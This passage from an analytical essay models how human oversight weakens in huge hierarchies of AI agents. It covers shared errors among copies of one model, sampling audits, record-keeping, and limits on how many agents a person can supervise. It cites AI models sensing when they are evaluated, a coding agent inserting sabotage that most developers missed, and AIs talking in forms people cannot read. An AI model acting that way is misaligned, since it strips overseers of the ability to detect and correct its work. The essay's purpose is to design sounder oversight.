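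The noise models predict that layers of AI managers built from copies of one AI model will stop fewer faults if the copies miss the same ones. Suppose each of the five layers checks the work below and catches 90 percent of the faults that reach it. If the layers make independent mistakes, one fault in 100,000 gets past all five. If they all miss the same faults, one in ten gets past, and four of the five layers add no protection.

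Shared errors would weaken majority votes in the same way. After six links with 5 percent noise at each, a majority vote of three reports is wrong 5.9 percent of the time if the reports are independent and 23 percent of the time if they are always copies of one another. Researchers could test for shared errors by planting faults and giving any that one copy of a model misses to a second copy. If the second copy caught 90 percent of them, shared errors would not be a serious problem.

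Someone could also test the claim that volume matters most by planting important warnings at the bottom of a hierarchy of a thousand agents and one of a million, then comparing the share that reaches the people. If the shares were the same, the claim would be wrong, because the AI managers would be selecting what to pass up well enough that low coverage did little harm, as in Garicano's theory.

### Random checks

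A random sample works equally well in a firm of any size, as long as it is small compared with the number of reports. If a fault occurs in a share q of the reports, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 1 of every 10,000 reports, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of including an example. Raising the chance to 95 percent requires about 30,000 reports, which the two people would need 30 days to read.

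Reviewers also have to recognize the fault when they see it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that their coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Reviewers who recognized only 6 percent of the faults they read would need a sample of about 500,000, and those who recognized 44 percent would need 68,000. Reviewers looking for faults would presumably do better than developers trying to finish a task.

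How reviewers check the work also matters. In a controlled study cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people who oversaw a coding agent were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error. They missed them because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that could expose a particular mistake. A firm can measure this weakness by planting known faults in the sample and counting how many its reviewers find.

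The people should draw the sample from the original work, because the reports that reach them include only what the managers chose to pass on. They should also draw it after the agents have finished, because an agent can't tell from its surroundings that someone will check its work later. Calvo and Wellisz showed how much supervision depends on workers not knowing when a check will come, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models can already detect when someone is evaluating them.

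Sampling can show that a fault exists, but it misses most of the faulty reports. If 1 in 10,000 reports is faulty, a million reports contain about 100 faulty ones, and a sample of 30,000 would typically find three. If the firm has to correct individual mistakes, the amount of checking grows with the number of agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's. For a million cases a day, that would take roughly 590 to 780 people, even if each case took no longer to review than a 200-word report.

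### Rewriting from the records

Writing each summary from the original record was the most effective remedy in Liu's experiments. If each link has a fidelity of 0.90, a report keeps 53 percent of its content after six links. A single agent with the same fidelity would keep 90 percent if it wrote directly from a complete record.

Rewriting the report helps only if the record is fairly complete. If the record contains a share r of what happened, the rewritten report keeps 0.90r, which exceeds 53 percent only if r is above 0.59. With three links instead of six, r would have to be above 0.81. The deeper the hierarchy, the less complete the record has to be.

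Such a record is hard to keep. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the details of an agent's work as dense, lengthy and spread across components that can change or disappear. Gaps in the record also do more harm if the agents decide what to record, because they may leave out the part that matters.

The record should show what the agents did as well as what they wrote about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the visible reasoning of AI models is becoming a weaker guide to their behavior. Liu's records contained only the agents' actions and what they saw on the screen, yet other agents could still work out the rules from them. A record of actions may therefore be enough to reconstruct what happened, but people would often have to guess why an agent acted as it did.

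People could not read all these records. Long and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 3,200 words for one task. If a million agents each finished one task a day, reading everything would take 32,000 people. An AI system would have to write the summary, and people would have to check that system by sampling.

Signatures offer less protection than a full record. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agents it hired and send a signed statement up the chain. The person at the top then monitors how well the agent directly below monitors others. A signature prevents anyone from altering the statement on its way up, so the statement is one of Downs's distortion-proof messages, but the original judgment can still be wrong.

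### Could AI firms escape these limits?

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a firm of advanced AIs could avoid most of these losses. He says he is only 25 percent sure that the essay is roughly right, and it is about future AIs that can do nearly anything a person can, not the models in the experiments above.

Patel starts from the fact that a firm can copy software. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees, so he depends on filtered reports. An AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of itself. The copies would have the same aims and standard of judgment, which would remove the motive for the distortions Tullock and Downs described.

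A central AI could also learn from everything the copies saw. They would exchange their internal numerical states instead of sentences, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The firm could also buy more computing power so that its chief executive could attend to more, which Patel thinks could be worth $100 billion a year to Google.

In the models, fidelity and α would approach 1, and reading capacity would grow with the number of agents. Both rates of decline would then be close to zero, and Williamson's limit would disappear. This seriously challenges the models that limit a firm's size, because they generally assume that the capacity of whoever is at the top cannot be increased. Combining the information need not take long either. By Radner's arithmetic, adding up a million reports takes at least 21 periods, compared with 11 for a thousand.

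Patel also uses Coase's theory to argue that cheaper internal communication would make firms larger, but he doesn't expect one firm to take over everything. He agrees with the writer Gwern Branwen that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, such as profit and loss, to keep them from drifting from what customers want.

An AI that has access to information may still use it badly. Chu and Shen found that language models can struggle even with a message that contains everything they need, and that a shorter message can require more reasoning from the model that receives it. Patel suggests in a footnote that AIs may do better if they keep communicating in separate symbols, because compressing a thought forces them to find what matters in it. Some compression might therefore remain even in his ideal firm.

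Copies also share mistakes. Thirty thousand copies of one manager would have no private ambitions, but they could all overlook the same fault or pursue the same badly chosen goal. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy dependence on a few underlying models a "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could lead to cascades of failures. Patel's firm would need some other source of independent judgment, such as markets, though markets may respond only after a mistake has caused harm.

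Patel himself makes the most important reply. He expects an "intensified principal-agent problem" between AI executives who know everything and shareholders who know roughly nothing. The AIs might understand the firm perfectly while its owners still read 238 words a minute. If the AIs stopped using language among themselves, people could no longer read even a sample of their messages unless an AI translated them.

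His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that control loss will limit the size of an AI firm, but a much weaker reason to think that people will be able to control one. In the example, improvements inside the firm could bring the accuracy exponent close to zero while the exponent for human coverage stayed at −1.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate, but they don't estimate the number. They expect it to vary with the goal, the field, and how much the firm values reliability over cost. An AI manager at the center of an organization would have its own limit, set by computing power and delay.

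The best available figures on how many AI agents one person can run at once come from programmers. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organization who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and the most that each developer had run in the usual way ranged from three to eight. One also described giving small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. In the example, each of the two people oversees five AI managers, near the middle of the three-to-eight range.

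In a second study, 16 developers used a planning screen and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. They completed short coding tasks 63 percent faster and supervised about one more agent at the busiest moments, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A firm that adopted such tools could produce more work for each person to check.

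Programming may also be an easy case. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that software can test other software automatically and coding errors appear quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person to judge it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Zhu and colleagues, that human oversight is hardest to expand where work is easy to do and hard to verify. It adds that the speed and volume of AI work strain legal accountability even when one person oversees one agent. AI monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch.

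Many firms still keep people closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a finding by Pan and colleagues that 68 percent of 86 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A firm could not keep this up with a million agents. If each agent needed one intervention a day and each intervention took a minute, the firm would need about 2,400 full-time staff to handle them.

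Even rare requests would overwhelm the two people in the example. If each agent asked for a decision once a month, the pair would face about 33,000 requests a day, or nearly 80 a minute over seven hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, and recommend interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

They also suggest points in the chain at which an agent must accept full liability for everything done below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. If there were such a point at each of the ten top AI managers, the two people would have only ten agents to answer, but they would depend on those ten agents' judgment about the other 1,111,100 agents.
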